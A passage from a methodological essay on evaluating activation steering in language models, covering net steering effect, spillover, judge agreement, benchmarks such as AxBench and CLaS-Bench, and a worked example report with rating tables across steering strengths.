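(The figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding.) The net effect more than doubles, but the target effect rises by only 1.6 points. Most of the gain comes from spillover falling below 50%, which means that steered answers emphasise the other values less than ordinary answers do. Only some users would want that. On future ethics, the steered answer usually loses on the intended value, but the net effect is still positive because it loses on the other values more often. The net effect also combines two results into one number, so reports should give the target effect and spillover beside it.

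Individual verdicts are noisy. Two judges agreed only moderately on single comparisons (a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), although their results for whole methods were close. So the net steering effect is better for comparing methods over hundreds of answers than for making decisions about one answer.

On AxBench, comparing steered answers with the unsteered answer would soon stop measuring how strongly they express the target. The unsteered answer rarely mentions the bridge, so a steered answer with a faint mention would win as reliably as one with a vivid mention. Comparing the two steered answers with each other would show which expresses the target more strongly, and spillover could still be measured against the unsteered answer.

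A simpler pairwise report can also use existing ratings, counting wins on each rating separately and using only the order of the levels. In the human ratings collected for *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, CCS scored at least as high as the unsteered model on the concept for 97% of instructions, on fluency for 67%, and on relevance for 59%. Its answers were therefore less relevant than the unsteered model's on about four instructions in ten.

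### Where one number is useful

Reporting a profile of scores takes up space that a benchmark may need for something else. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests eight ways of making a model answer in a chosen language, across 32 languages. It scores each method in each language by the harmonic mean of the share of outputs in the right language and the outputs' average relevance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The main results therefore fit in a single table, and plots show the two components separately.

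That table combines two measures, which makes differences between languages easier to see than they might have been in a longer list. On a Llama model, DiffMean averages 84.5 out of 100, against 67.7 for an English prompt that requests the language. But the prompt does better in six of the 32 languages, including Maltese, where it scores 68.7 and DiffMean scores 15.6.

A single score is more necessary for tuning and training than for reporting. A search over steering strengths has to choose one. Castillo and colleagues plot whole curves, then choose a strength for their later tests by the harmonic mean of the concept and fluency ratings. But the score need not be a mean. When they train an attacker to undo the steering with added text, they reward it by the drop in the concept rating, or give it zero if fluency falls below a minimum. A paper can also use a single score for tuning or training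 without using it to decide which method is best.

The strongest argument for a fixed total is that it limits selective reporting. Someone with three ratings, several quality levels and two kinds of minimum to choose from can usually find a comparison that their method wins, and a benchmark that names one score in advance prevents this. A leaderboard also needs some way to rank its entries. Naming a quality level in advance, however, would protect against selective reporting equally well and give a clearer result. A total seems adequate for tuning, but a claim that one leading method steers better than another needs the separate ratings as well.

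### A report for one method

A useful report can still be short. Suppose a team steers a model towards 200 concepts and tests each with five instructions, which gives 1,000 responses.

The team starts with its rule and the reason for it. It uses one strength for all concepts, the one with the highest overall score on separate tuning instructions, because its intended user generates several answers and discards any that lack the concept, go off topic or can't be read. At that strength the overall score on the test is 0.67, and the ratings look like this:

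| Rating | Share of 0s | Share of 1s | Share of 2s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 36% | 19% | 45% | 1.09 |
| Relevance | 18% | 17% | 65% | 1.47 |
| Fluency | 13% | 42% | 45% | 1.32 |

The shares of 0s add up to 67%, but only 55% of the responses score zero overall, since some fail in more than one way. The team therefore counts the causes separately:

| What got a 0 | Share of responses |
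|---|---|
| Only the concept | 34% |
| Only relevance | 8% |
| Only fluency | 3% |
| More than one rating | 10% |
| Nothing | 45% |

Most of the failures are readable, relevant answers without the concept, which might suggest steering harder. The averages at other strengths show what that would cost:

| Strength, relative to the chosen one | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
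| 0 (unsteered) | 0.17 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Increasing the steering strength by half raises the concept rating by 0.22 but lowers relevance by 0.49 and fluency by 0.38. It would be better to try a separate strength for each concept.

A developer who publishes every answer can apply a different rule to the same report, such as requiring relevance and fluency each to stay at 90% or more of their unsteered averages. Half strength passes, but the team's choice fails, with relevance at 77% and fluency at 88%. Switching to half strength would lower the arithmetic mean only slightly, from 1.29 to 1.28.
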